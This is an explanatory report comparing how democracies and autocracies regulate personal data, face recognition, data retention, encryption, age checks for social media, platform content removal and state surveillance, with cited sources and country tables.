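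### A law in most countries

Sweden enacted the first national data privacy law in 1973. By March 2025, 172 countries had such laws, with an average of 3.3 countries adopting them each year since 1973 and 5.4 each year since 2020 (Greenleaf, 2025, *172 countries with data privacy laws*).

Other counts differ because they use other definitions. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, listed 120 countries in 2017 and 137 in 2024 (IAPP, *Identifying global privacy laws, relevant DPAs*). By January 2025 the figure was 144 (Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey, *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*). The latest edition lists 179 of 240 jurisdictions, home to over 6.6 billion people, or about 80% of the world's population (Simpson, *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory*). The increase does not mean that 35 more countries passed laws, because a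 list of 240 must include territories as well as countries, and the 144 countries already covered about 82% of the world's population.

Many autocracies also have national data laws. By the IAPP's count, roughly 50 of the world's 195 or so countries had no such law in January 2025, and V-Dem classifies 92 countries as autocracies. Even if every country without a law were an autocracy, about 40 autocracies would still have had one. The true number is higher because the United States, a democracy, is among the countries without a national law.

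Whether a country has a data privacy law is therefore another measure with a ceiling, and the contents of the laws are a better guide than their number. Greenleaf (2025), in *Global data privacy laws 2025*, concludes for the first time that revisions to existing laws now matter more than new laws in countries that had none.

### Four sets of rules

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, and China's Personal Information Protection Law (translated in full by Creemers and Webster, 2021) took effect in November 2021. India passed its Digital Personal Data Protection Act (India Code, 2023) in August 2023. The detailed rules followed in November 2025, after 6,915 public comments, according to PIB, the Indian government's press office.

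Cullen International (2025) compared 14 major jurisdictions, and only the United States had no national data privacy framework. It has the Privacy Act for federal agencies and separate laws for areas such as health, credit and children's data. *International U.S. Data Privacy Laws and Regulations You Need to Know* counts 24 states with comprehensive consumer privacy laws, 20 of them in effect by July 2026.

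| | European Union | China | India | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duties on companies | Need consent or another legal basis; must limit, secure and delete data; fines up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | Much the same; fines up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue | Need consent or a listed "legitimate use"; must secure and erase data; most duties start in May 2027 | Depend on the industry and the state |
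| Exemptions for state bodies | A separate directive covers the police; national security is outside the GDPR | State bodies are covered, but need no consent for their legal duties and can skip notice that would impede them | The government can exempt an agency completely | Federal agencies are covered, with wide exemptions for law enforcement and intelligence |
| Independent regulator | Required in every member state | No; the internet regulator leads, with ministries and local governments | A Board that is independent in law, but the government appoints its members | None for the whole government; the Federal Trade Commission polices companies |
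| Ability to sue the government | Yes, including for compensation | Possible on paper, in courts that answer to the Communist Party | Not in civil courts over matters that belong to the Board; constitutional challenges remain | Yes, but damages require proof of financial loss |
| Limits on sending data abroad | Only with adequate protection at the other end, or safeguards such as standard contracts | Security assessment, certification or standard contract; local storage for state bodies and large holders | Allowed unless the government restricts it; it can order some data to stay in India | No general limit, but restrictions on bulk data going to countries such as China and Russia |

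The two laws are most alike in the first row, where they place similar duties on companies. A bank in Paris or Shanghai that uses software to reject a loan application must explain the decision if the customer asks, and the customer can refuse to let software alone decide. In both places people can also see, correct and sometimes delete the data a company holds on them, and can withdraw their consent. China's maximum fine is a larger share of revenue than Europe's.

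### Who decides what the state needs

China's law also applies to the state. Article 34 limits state bodies' use of personal data to what is necessary for their legal duties, and its wording largely fits European standards. European public bodies can also use personal data without consent to carry out tasks that the law gives them. The two systems differ in who checks whether the use of the data was necessary.

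In the EU, an independent regulator can investigate a ministry and anyone affected can take it to court, but the GDPR lets each member state decide whether regulators may fine public bodies. China's lead regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, also runs internet censorship and serves as the office of a Communist Party commission. It can fine companies, but when a state body breaks the law, the regulator or the body's own superiors order it to correct the fault and discipline the officials responsible.

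The Chinese law lets people sue a data holder that rejects their request, and a holder that causes harm has to pay unless it can prove it was not at fault. Only prosecutors, consumer organisations designated by law and organisations chosen by the Cyberspace Administration can sue on behalf of many people. Independent campaign groups have brought some of the most important European cases against state surveillance, but no Chinese group could do the same without official approval. People also cannot challenge collection they never hear about. According to *Data Protected PRC*, a guide by the law firm Linklaters, duties to disclose data to the authorities generally override China's data protection rules.

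On paper, India's law exempts the state more completely than China's does. The central government can exempt any agency from the whole Act in the interests of, among other things, state security, public order or friendly relations with foreign countries. If an exempt agency passes data to the central government, the Act does not apply to what the government does with it. Other state bodies have lighter duties than companies and, for example, need not erase data once it has served its purpose.

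The Act also makes it easier for the government to link existing records. In one of the Act's illustrations, a pregnant woman gives her details to enrol in a maternity programme, and the government may then use them to check whether she qualifies for any other prescribed benefit. A welfare office could do a lot of good this way, but people who agree to one use have no say over the others. The government can also allow the same reuse of its older registers by issuing a notice.

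The law's remedies are weak. Penalties go into the central government's account, so a fine on a ministry would return to the government and victims would receive nothing. Nobody can sue the government over acts done in good faith under the law. The Data Protection Board is the only body that can hear most complaints, and the government appoints its members for renewable two-year terms. Chaudhary (2026), in *India's Data Protection Board*, calls the board "Established In Law, Absent In Fact", although courts were already referring people to it.

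The timing also favours the state. Under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025), most duties towards the public begin in May 2027, eighteen months after publication. But a change to India's freedom of information law, which journalists and campaigners use to find out what the state is doing, including what it is buying, took effect at once. According to Scroll's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* (2025), the change bars the release of personal information about public officials even where publication would serve a larger public interest.

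America's main limit on government files is older than any of these laws. MLex's *Once a global rarity, data protection laws 'becoming ubiquitous,' new research shows* traces it to the Privacy Act of 1974, which set fair practices for data held by federal agencies. Agencies can exempt many police and intelligence files, and the Act protects only citizens and permanent residents. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that people suing under it could recover money only for financial loss. In the model of cost and penalty, an award of 500 to each person watched was enough to stop a government from watching everyone. Most people lose no money when an agency misuses their records, so the expected award under this ruling is close to zero. Courts can still order an agency to stop, and the Constitution also gives some protection. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get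 a week or more of a phone's location history from a phone company.

State privacy laws add few limits on government because they bind businesses and mostly exempt government agencies. A federal board oversees counterterrorism surveillance, but it lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump dismissed three of its members.

Regulators elsewhere do not divide clearly between democracies and autocracies either. Cullen International (2026) found a single data protection authority in 10 of 14 jurisdictions, but a single authority can still take orders from the government.

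### Keeping data at home

Governments limit data transfers for different reasons, and the reason affects who can read the data afterwards. The EU wants to protect Europeans' data when it goes to countries with weaker safeguards. In 2015 and 2020, the EU's Court of Justice struck down agreements on data transfers to the United States, largely because American intelligence agencies had too much access to the data and Europeans had no adequate way to challenge it. In 2023, the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion, the largest fine under the GDPR, for transferring Europeans' data to the United States.

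Companies can send data out of China by three routes: a government security assessment, certification, or a standard contract. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) reports that China eased the thresholds for these routes in 2024. Operators of critical infrastructure and companies with data on very large numbers of people must store the data in China. Nobody may hand data stored there to a foreign court or police force without official approval.

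Such storage rules are known as data localisation. They keep data away from foreign agencies but within easy reach of the domestic police. How much this adds to surveillance depends on how freely the police can demand data, so the same rule is more dangerous in China than in Germany. In 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million, partly because the company had not shown that Europeans' data received equivalent protection when its staff in China accessed it. China's privacy law, in force for more than three years by then, was not enough to show this, because other Chinese laws give security agencies access to data.

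India's approach is in between. Companies can send data abroad by default, but the government can restrict transfers to particular countries. It can also order the largest data holders to keep certain data in India, on the advice of a committee of officials it appoints.

American rules have moved closer to the Chinese reasoning. New federal rules restrict transfers of bulk sensitive data to "countries of concern", and a 2024 Act stops data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to countries such as China or to companies those countries control. The Act does not stop a broker from selling the same data to an American police force. Democracies and autocracies may therefore be converging on the idea that personal data are a security asset, without becoming more alike in how closely they watch their own people.

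### Rules on face recognition

The EU and China both have recent rules that apply to face recognition, and the police get very different treatment under each.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some uses outright. Since February 2025 nobody in the EU may build face databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet or camera footage, or use biometric data to infer such things as a person's race or political opinions, with some exceptions for the police. The Act also bans police from using live face recognition in public places, except where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

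- finding particular victims of crimes such as abduction or trafficking, or missing people
- preventing a specific, serious and imminent threat to life, or a real threat of a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

A member state must first pass its own law to allow any of these. The police then need approval from a court or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency they can start without approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours and, if refused, stop and delete the results. Police could legally scan a station for a murder suspect, but not for shoplifters or for everyone who attended a banned demonstration.

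The limits are weaker for searches of recorded footage. Police looking for a particular suspect need approval within 48 hours, but they need none for a first attempt to identify someone from evidence directly linked to an offence. A protester may find a search of the footage the next day as frightening as a live one. The Act classes systems for such searches as high-risk, and the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for these systems. The Act also exempts systems used only for national security, and gives the EU's own large border and migration databases until the end of 2030 to comply.

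China's *Security Management Measures for the Application of Facial Recognition Technology* took effect on 1 June 2025. A company must have a specific purpose and a real need for face recognition, and must assess the risks first. It cannot make a face scan the only way to prove identity if another method would work. Nobody may install face recognition equipment in hotel rooms, public toilets or changing rooms. A company that stores the faces of 100,000 people must register with the authorities. These rules protect people from landlords, shops and hotels, and some are more specific than anything in the GDPR.

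But the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, issued the measures jointly with the Cyberspace Administration. Cameras in public places must be necessary for public security and carry clear signs, as Article 26 of the privacy law already requires. That article also says that images collected in public can be used only for public security unless the person consents. This stops a shopping centre from using its security cameras for marketing, but it does not stop the police, whose purpose is public security. The measures have no list of serious crimes and require no approval from a judge.

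The United States has no federal law on face recognition. Some cities have banned their police from using it. Illinois lets people sue companies that collect their face data without consent, but its law exempts government agencies. Police practice under each of these systems is a separate question.

### How states get data from companies

A state can look up someone's past calls only if the phone company kept the records. A 2006 EU directive required phone and internet companies to keep records of everyone's communications for between six months and two years. The records showed who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The Court of Justice struck the directive down in 2014, after a challenge by the campaign group Digital Rights Ireland. In 2016 it ruled that member states could not require general retention in their own laws to fight crime.

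Governments complained, and the Court later partly relaxed its limits. In 2020 it allowed governments to order general retention for a limited time if they faced a serious national security threat that was genuine and present or foreseeable, and if a court or independent body could review the order. France has repeatedly renewed a one-year order under this exception. In 2022 the Court rejected a German law that required retention for only four to ten weeks. In 2024 it accepted the general retention of internet addresses, under strict conditions, to identify people suspected of ordinary offences such as illegal downloading. The Commission has since begun work on a new EU law.

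India has done the opposite. From May 2027 every organisation that handles personal data under the Act must keep the data, the related traffic records and its logs for at least a year, so that they are available for purposes including state security and any function the state performs under law. An online shop, for example, must keep a customer's purchase records for at least a year even if the customer deletes the account. Britain, which has left the EU, also allows retention, but for at most a year and only when a minister orders a particular operator to do it and a senior judge approves.

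Chinese law requires network operators to keep logs for at least six months. The United States, the only one of the four countries without a general privacy law, does not require internet companies to keep their customers' data. Many keep it anyway to sell advertising, and government agencies can then demand it or buy it from brokers.

The rules for reading the stored data differ just as much. The Court of Justice requires a court or an independent body to approve police access in advance, except in emergencies, and in 2021 it ruled that Estonian prosecutors were not independent enough to give that approval. American police need a warrant for some data and only a subpoena for other data. Chinese companies must cooperate with the police and security agencies, which approve their own requests internally. India's new rules are closer to China's than to Europe's. For state security, the government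 or the head of the agency designates the officer who signs the demand. The government can also forbid the company to tell the person concerned if disclosure might harm state security.

Democratic governments' demands most resemble those of autocracies when they concern encryption. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so the company cannot give the government a readable copy. China's 2015 counter-terrorism law obliges internet companies to help the police decrypt data. India's 2021 rules for online platforms require large messaging services to be able to identify who first sent a message. WhatsApp has challenged this requirement in court because it would have to weaken its encryption to comply. In early 2025, newspapers reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups. British law prevented Apple from confirming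 this, but Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to British users. In August, American officials said Britain had agreed to withdraw the demand, and in October newspapers reported a new order limited to British users.

Britain's order needed approval from a senior judge, unlike a Chinese one. This matters a lot to the person whose backup the police want to read, but less to other users, because a weakness in the encryption exposes them too. The European Court of Human Rights made a similar point in 2024, when it ruled against a Russian demand that the messaging service Telegram decrypt its users' communications. Russia had already left the court's jurisdiction, but the reasoning applies to the court's 46 member states, including Britain.

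The EU and China are further apart on data retention than they were in 2006, when European law required companies to keep records of everyone. But some democracies have moved towards the autocracies on encryption.

### A Brussels effect, or rival models?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's power to set rules for the rest of the world without negotiating them. *The Brussels Effect* (2020) attributes this power to a market that companies cannot afford to leave, strict rules and regulators who can enforce them. A company that has to rebuild its systems for Europe may find it cheaper to use the same system everywhere. It then has a reason to want its own government to impose similar rules on its competitors.

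There is good evidence that something like this happened to privacy law. CEPA, a think tank that maps the GDPR's influence, finds that countries have preferred European-style rules, partly because they share Europe's concerns and partly to keep data flowing with Europe. Albania, for example, passed a law in December 2024 that is explicitly aligned with the GDPR. Even Saudi Arabia, a closed autocracy, has published standard contracts for data transfers, a tool also used in European law. *Privacy Law in 2026* (Krishnamoorthy, Naoe and colleagues, 2026), a survey for a software industry group, also finds that much of the world has comprehensive privacy laws, but that governments vary widely in how they apply them.

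European data rules influence foreign companies because those companies want to sell in Europe, a motive that the police in Riyadh or Xinjiang lack. A government can therefore adopt the European rules for companies and keep its trade without restricting its own agencies. The main exception is that the EU examines a country's surveillance laws before declaring the country safe for data. After the Court of Justice's 2020 ruling, the United States set up a special review court for Europeans' complaints about American intelligence agencies. European pressure did change surveillance rules there, but the United States is a democracy that had strong commercial reasons to agree, and the new court sits inside the Justice Department.

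In *Digital Empires* (2023), Bradford describes three rival models of regulation. The American model relies on markets, the Chinese on the state, and the European on individual rights. The American model spreads through private companies, the Chinese through infrastructure that Chinese companies build abroad, and the European through law. The two books are compatible, because a country can copy Europe's privacy law and also buy China's cameras. Many have probably done so, given how many countries have such laws and how widely Chinese systems sell.

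The rival models are the better guide to surveillance, because limits on the state have spread far less than duties on companies. They don't explain everything, though. India's law takes its language of consent and erasure from the same tradition as the GDPR, but its access rules give officials powers they can use without an independent body's approval. Whether this is evidence of convergence depends on how India is classified. Polity's last public scores made it a democracy, but V-Dem counts it as an electoral autocracy, in which case the law is ordinary autocratic behaviour. Europe's model is changing too, as Simpson notes that the Commission has proposed significant reforms to the GDPR.

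Indian courts may still narrow the state's powers. In 2017 the Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right, which the state can restrict only by law, for a legitimate purpose and in proportion to it. *21 news outlets move SC against Centre's data privacy law* (Mohanty, 2026) reports that 21 news organisations, including NDTV and CNN-News18, have asked the court to review the Act, partly because they fear it could expose their confidential sources to the government. The court asked the government to respond and listed the case for 17 November 2026, along with other pending challenges (Deccan Chronicle, *SC Notice to Centre on Plea Challenging Data Protection Law*, 2026).

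## Platform rules: identity checks and content removal

Data laws mostly govern information that an organisation already holds, but platform rules can make a company ask its users for more information or delete what they have written. Both democracies and autocracies have adopted many such rules in the past decade, and governments have borrowed them from one another.

### How a platform checks an age

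Age assurance is any check that estimates or verifies an internet user's age. The Australian Government's *Social Media Minimum Age Fact sheet* (2026) distinguishes three methods that collect very different amounts of data.

- Age inference uses what the platform already knows, such as how long someone has held an account, what interests them and who their friends are. An account opened in 2009 almost certainly does not belong to a 14-year-old. The user hands over nothing new, but the method works only because the platform has been profiling its users all along. Companies can also buy clues from data brokers.
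- Age estimation analyses a person's face, voice or language. Software might look at a selfie for wrinkles or facial hair. It doesn't need a name, but it does need the face, and it often misjudges older teenagers and young adults.
- Age verification takes the date of birth from an official document such as a passport, usually with a photo to show that the document belongs to the user. It is the most accurate method and collects the most.

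Many platforms pay outside companies to do this work, and the data can leak from those companies too. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers had compromised a contractor that handled appeals from users whose age the software had misjudged. According to Vesteinsson, the breach may have exposed 70,000 photos of government IDs.

Platforms can limit the damage by first inferring a user's age and asking for a selfie or a document only if they are still in doubt, so most adults never have to prove their age. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, recommends this approach in *New regulatory guidance released to support social media industry*.

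### Australia's first year

In December 2025 Australia became the first country to ban under-16s from holding social media accounts. The ban covers ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. A court can fine a platform up to A$49.5 million for failing to take "reasonable steps" to enforce it. Platforms may not insist on government identification, and they must destroy the data they collect for age checks once it has served its purpose.

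According to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and blocked more than 310,000 others by March 2026. Many children had several accounts, so the number of children affected is smaller. Meta reported that the ban had affected about 1.5 million Facebook and Instagram accounts over the first year, and credited "proactive AI enforcement" among other measures, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026).

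Surveys suggest a much smaller effect. eSafety's ongoing study of more than 4,000 children and families found that the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1% in three months, while the share using social media at all fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. A separate survey of 898 parents found a bigger drop in account holding, from 49.7% to 31.3%. The surveys covered different groups, and some parents may not know what their children are doing. The larger study found that parents of some groups of children, particularly girls and those aged 10 to 12, had become less aware of their children's social media use.

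Children kept their accounts mainly because platforms had not checked their ages. Two thirds of parents whose children still had accounts said the platform had not yet asked for proof of age. Some platforms also let children repeat the same test until they passed. If face software had a one-in-five chance of wrongly passing a 14-year-old on each independent attempt, a child who tried five times would have about a two-in-three chance of getting through.

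So far the ban has been fairly unintrusive, but it has let a fair number of under-16s through. In one early survey that Vesteinsson cites, a fifth of the children had submitted a face photo and a tenth had used a government ID. Stricter enforcement would mean checking more people, including adults, because a platform cannot identify its under-16s without also working out which users are older.

### What age limits are for

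The case for age limits rests on the harm children encounter online, including bullying, grooming and feeds designed to keep them scrolling. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for deliberately designing addictive platforms for children. In August Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and change its products to settle a child safety lawsuit, according to CEPA's *Mapping the spread of child safety rules* (2026). In Europe, 75% of people surveyed want governments to set a minimum age.

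Families also find it hard to act alone, because a child who leaves Instagram while all their friends stay loses touch with them. A limit for everyone makes leaving less isolating. Early results from Australia's ban are only weak evidence for this argument, because the published comparison is before and after, with no similar country as a control. The share of children who felt they were missing out by not having social media fell from 43.3% to 36.3%, and parents felt less pressure. Some children reported better relationships, while others felt cut off from their friends. eSafety considers it too early to judge whether the ban has worked.

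Critics doubt that the benefits will justify the checks. In March 2026, 371 privacy and security experts signed an open letter questioning whether governments could enforce such bans effectively and securely. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, would rather make platforms safer by design, since children also use them to find information and express themselves. The American digital rights group EFF objects that adults lose anonymity and privacy just to read legal material. TechRadar's *Age verification changed the internet in 2025* reports that Britain's Online Safety Act has already led Reddit to put age checks on communities devoted to mental health support and news from conflict zones.

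The privacy objection is weaker against inference than against document checks, and weaker where platforms actually delete the data. It is strongest where a government wants to identify its critics.

### From Canberra to Ankara

By June 2026, 10 of the 38 countries in *Freedom on the Net 2026* had proposed, passed or implemented age-assurance laws for social media or other non-pornographic content. This count treats proposals the same as laws in force. The countries discussed below are not the same ten, but they also include both.

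| | Rule | Status in late 2026 | Main obstacle or weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia | No accounts for under-16s on ten platforms | In force since December 2025 | Two challenges in the High Court |
| Indonesia | No under-16s on "high-risk" platforms | In force since March 2026 | Slow implementation of the data-protection law |
| United States | State laws; 19 states had one by June | Most on hold | Lawsuits over free speech |
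| United Kingdom | Age checks for adult content; under-16 ban planned | Checks in force; ban due in early 2027 | Parliament has yet to pass the ban |
| European Union | Ban for under-13s, supervised accounts at 13 to 15 | Proposed in September 2026 | Needs agreement from Parliament and member states |
| Turkey | No accounts for under-15s; age checks through a state portal | In force since November 2026 | Existing users have until March 2027 |
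| China | Real names behind all accounts | Required since at least 2012 | None of note |

Indonesian officials said platforms had deleted 4.7 million accounts by June, 4.1 million of them on TikTok. Malaysia's ban took effect in June. Gabon also adopted a ban, in the same year it cut off all social media for about two months during anti-government protests. The United Arab Emirates, a closed autocracy, has approved a ban for under-15s.

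A democracy started the wave of social media bans for children, and autocracies are among the countries that followed. Some of the harshest censors have less need for such a ban. Russia already blocks or restricts Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and YouTube, and a senior member of its parliament said it was not preparing a ban for children.

Courts have done far more to slow the laws in democracies. American judges have blocked most of the state laws on social media because they treat websites differently according to their content, for example by burdening social networks but exempting professional networks. Pornography is the exception, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring proof of age on sites with material obscene to minors (*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*). *Laws to Protect Children* (Vance 2026) explains that such laws face "intermediate scrutiny", which requires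 a state to show that a law serves an important purpose without restricting much more speech than it needs to. This test is easier to pass than the strictest one.

France's parliament passed a ban on social networks for under-15s in July 2026. A month later the Constitutional Council ruled that the ban would infringe minors' freedom of expression, and the government is now adding parental controls to the bill. Australia's High Court heard two challenges to the country's ban in November. A Sydney rights group and Reddit both argue that the ban restricts political communication (ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026)). The companies that want the law struck down can afford good lawyers, but most people on a police watchlist cannot.

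### Names behind accounts

In 2007 South Korea began requiring large websites to verify the identity of anyone who posted comments. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users from one Korean company, and in August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down as a restriction on free speech. Four months later China's legislature ordered internet companies nationwide to collect their users' real names.

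Chinese users can still post under a nickname, but the company has to know who they are, and the police can ask for that information. Since July 2025 the state has also offered an officially voluntary national online identity, which gives users a code to show websites in place of a name. The code protects people from companies that might leak or sell their details, but the police ministry helps run the system and can look up whose code it is.

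Turkey has adopted something in between. Its ban on social media for under-15s works through e-Devlet, the government's online portal. When parliament passed the bill in April 2026, Vesteinsson feared that it would tie every account to a real name, in a country where people regularly go to prison for criticising the president. The detailed rules, published in October, are less intrusive than that. Users get a digital token from e-Devlet and upload it to the platform. The token shows only whether they are at least 15 and whether they are at least 18, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye sets rules for under-15 social media ban*.

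A token without a name can still lead back to a person. Suppose the portal records giving token 48213 to a particular citizen, and the platform records that account @ankara_blog uploaded it. Anyone with both records can identify the person who runs the account. If the portal keeps no record, or the platform deletes the token after checking it, the link disappears. The user's anonymity therefore depends on record-keeping that outsiders cannot see, and the government has a strong motive to keep the records. Bianet's *Turkey's under-15 social media ban could require adults to verify age* (2026) warns that the rules could also affect adults and anonymous accounts.

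European democracies are also turning to state-built identity apps. Greece plans to enforce its proposed ban with its Kids Wallet app, Cyprus intends to add age checks to its Digital Citizen app, and Poland wants to use its digital identity app. Users may not find these apps very different from e-Devlet.

### Proving an age without giving a name

Engineers can design age checks that require less trust in the record-keepers. A bank or passport office checks the user's date of birth once and puts a digitally signed certificate on the user's phone. When a website asks for proof of age, the phone confirms only that the user is over 16. The site never learns who the user is, and the bank or passport office never learns which site requested the proof. Since 2025, France's media regulator has required pornography sites to offer at least one method with this "double anonymity".

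The simplest version sends the same certificate every time, so two websites can compare records and discover that they have the same visitor. Techdirt's *Internet Age-Gates Are A Growing Global Threat* (2026) raises this concern about the EU's age-verification app, whose long-term identifiers could allow tracking. The phone can instead carry a batch of certificates and use each one once, but the office that signed them could still recognise them if a website handed them over, as in the Turkish example.

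A zero-knowledge proof closes that gap. It is a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. The phone proves that it holds a valid certificate with a birth date before the cut-off without showing the certificate, so the website and the issuer have nothing to match.

These designs do not stop a child from borrowing a parent's phone, and they shut out people who have no papers or smartphone. Independent experts also need to be able to inspect the code to confirm that it works as advertised. But the designs show that a government can set an age limit and still let people stay anonymous. A government that insists on a traceable check when an untraceable one is available probably wants to be able to trace people.

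In 2012 China required an identity check behind every account, and hardly any democracy did. Several democracies now require some proof of age. The gap has therefore narrowed on whether people must prove anything to open an account, but much less on whether the police can find out who wrote a post.

### A German law and its imitators

In 2017 Germany passed the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) because lawmakers thought social networks were too slow to remove hate speech. It covered networks with more than two million users in Germany. After a complaint, a network had 24 hours to remove a "manifestly unlawful" post and generally seven days for less obvious cases, with fines of up to €50 million. The Act relied on a list of existing speech crimes, such as incitement to hatred. Networks that received many complaints had to publish regular reports. The authorities needed a court ruling that a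 post was illegal before they could fine a network for leaving it up.

Within weeks, members of Russia's ruling party proposed a bill with the same two-million threshold and 24-hour deadline. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, called it a copy-and-paste of the German law. Venezuela passed a law against hatred that November, with a six-hour deadline and prison terms of up to 20 years. Turkey's ruling party pointed to Germany when it tightened its own internet law in 2020. In *The Digital Berlin Wall*, Mchangama and Fiss (2019) counted 13 countries that had adopted or proposed similar rules. Freedom House rated the internet free in only three of them (Australia, France and the United Kingdom).

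The resemblance doesn't prove that Germany caused these laws. Russia and Venezuela were censoring the internet before 2017 and would probably have found another way to do it. The German example gave them a template and an answer to foreign critics.

| | Deadline | Penalty | Who decides that a post is illegal | How a user or platform can object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany, 2017 to 2024 | 24 hours or about 7 days | Up to €50 million | The platform, under existing criminal law | Court ruling before a fine; user appeals added in 2021 |
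| European Union, since 2024 | None fixed; act promptly | Up to 6% of worldwide revenue | The platform, or a national authority or court | Reasons for each removal, appeals, outside dispute bodies, courts |
| India, since February 2026 | 3 hours after an order | Loss of legal immunity for users' posts | Officials or a court | High courts |
| Vietnam, since 2019 | 24 hours after a request | Loss of service | Ministries | No independent body |

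### Deadlines travel better than courts

Democracies and autocracies both now set deadlines for platforms to remove content, and some of the shortest are in democracies. Since 2022, EU authorities have been able to order a platform to remove terrorist content within an hour. India cut its removal deadline from 36 hours to three. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove sexual images published without consent. Vesteinsson calls the Act's criminal ban on such images an important step, but notes that its removal rules lack safeguards against false reports.

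Short deadlines and large fines push platforms toward deleting too much. Suppose a post earns a platform one cent and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being illegal and bringing a €100,000 fine. Leaving it up costs the platform €100 on average, while deleting it costs one cent. A sensible company would delete the post, even though 999 out of 1,000 like it are legal. To change this incentive, the law must give platforms a reason to avoid wrongful deletion, such as an appeal they can lose. France's Constitutional Council used similar reasoning in 2020, when it struck down a 24-hour removal rule because it would lead platforms to remove lawful posts.

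The German results were milder than this suggests. In the first half of 2018, YouTube removed about 27% of the items people reported under the law, Facebook 21% and Twitter 11%. Platforms could be fined for systematic failures but not for single posts, so they had room to reject individual reports. These percentages don't show how many of the deleted posts were lawful, and they exclude posts that the companies deleted under their own rules. The figures are public only because the law required the companies to publish them.

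Vietnam's information ministry, the country's censor, said in October 2020 that Facebook was complying with 95% of its requests and YouTube with 90%. Earlier that year, state telecoms companies took Facebook's local servers offline for several weeks, until it agreed to remove more posts the government considered anti-state. The German and Vietnamese rates aren't directly comparable, since most of the German complaints came from ordinary users, but the gap fairly reflects how much freedom platforms have to refuse in each country.

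The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, replaced most of the German law and dropped its fixed deadlines. A platform that removes a post must tell the author why and hear an appeal, and the author can take the dispute to an outside body. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must also assess the risks they create and pay for independent audits. The first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading blue ticks, a poor advertising archive and barriers to researchers, not for leaving posts up.

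The Act bars governments from requiring platforms to monitor everything their users post, whereas a Russian law in force since 2021 requires large networks to look for banned content themselves. The difference is smaller in practice. No large platform can meet a deadline of a few hours by having people read every complaint, so most rely on automatic filters in democracies and autocracies alike, though the content they must filter differs.

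Independent regulation is the feature of platform laws that has spread least between countries. Even Germany's original law left enforcement to an office under the justice ministry. The Digital Services Act requires national regulators to be independent, but the European Commission, a political body, supervises the largest platforms. In Britain, an independent regulator, Ofcom, oversees platforms. Russia's regulator is a government agency that also blocks websites.

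Turkey has a regulator and courts, and the courts occasionally limit content removal. In a ruling published in January 2024, the Constitutional Court annulled a provision that judges had used to block articles for violating personal rights, often at the request of politicians and their associates. Judges can still block content on national security grounds. Under amendments that took effect in November 2026, a platform that breaks the rules faces fines of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue and cuts to its bandwidth, according to Moroglu Arseven's *New rules for social networks and game platforms in Türkiye*. Bandwidth cuts also punish users, because they make the site too slow to use.

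Careful wording is not enough to protect journalists in an elected system either. The Mexican state of San Luis Potosí made it a crime to use AI to imitate someone without permission or to spread disinformation, but exempted journalism. In May 2026, authorities used the law to detain two online journalists, apparently for reporting on a video in which a gang accused the governor of corruption. The governor said the video was AI-generated.

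## Surveillance systems in use, and what has stopped them

Police and intelligence agencies decide day to day whom to watch, and outsiders often learn about it only from a lawsuit or a leak. Systems built on similar software can differ in what data they combine, who may search them and for what purpose, who can object, and whether an objection has ever stopped any surveillance.

### Linked databases in American immigration enforcement

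Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) finds and deports people who are in the United States unlawfully. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, has run ICE's case-management system since 2014. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, says the system contains biometric traits, criminal records, and home and work addresses. The ACLU also quotes a funding document stating that the system includes US citizens, because they can be prosecuted too.

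Since September 2025, ICE agents have also used a Palantir app called ELITE. According to Fortune's *ICE allegedly uses Palantir tool tracking Medicaid data* (2026), the app uses government databases to build a dossier on each person it suggests as deportable, and scores how reliable their address is. One source is Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. heise online's *The architecture of deportation and Palantir's role in the new ICE system* describes how ICE can combine people's social media contacts with location data from their phones. Analysts can then work out when someone is usually at home, at work, at church or at the doctor, and predict where they will be.

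The government's purpose is to enforce immigration law, which Congress wrote and much of the public wants enforced. But many of the records come from people who provided them for other reasons. Democracy Forward, a legal group that has sued over the policy, also says that postal inspectors joined a task force that uses mail and package data to locate immigrants.

The clearest court defeat has been over tax records. American law keeps tax data confidential but lets the tax agency, the IRS, give investigators some information if they already have the taxpayer's name and address. In July 2025 the IRS began processing ICE requests for the last known addresses of up to 1.28 million people. According to the reporter Nate Raymond, it accepted a request if the address field contained any five- or nine-digit number, whether or not it was a real postcode, so ICE could in effect get a home address by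 entering a name and "99999".

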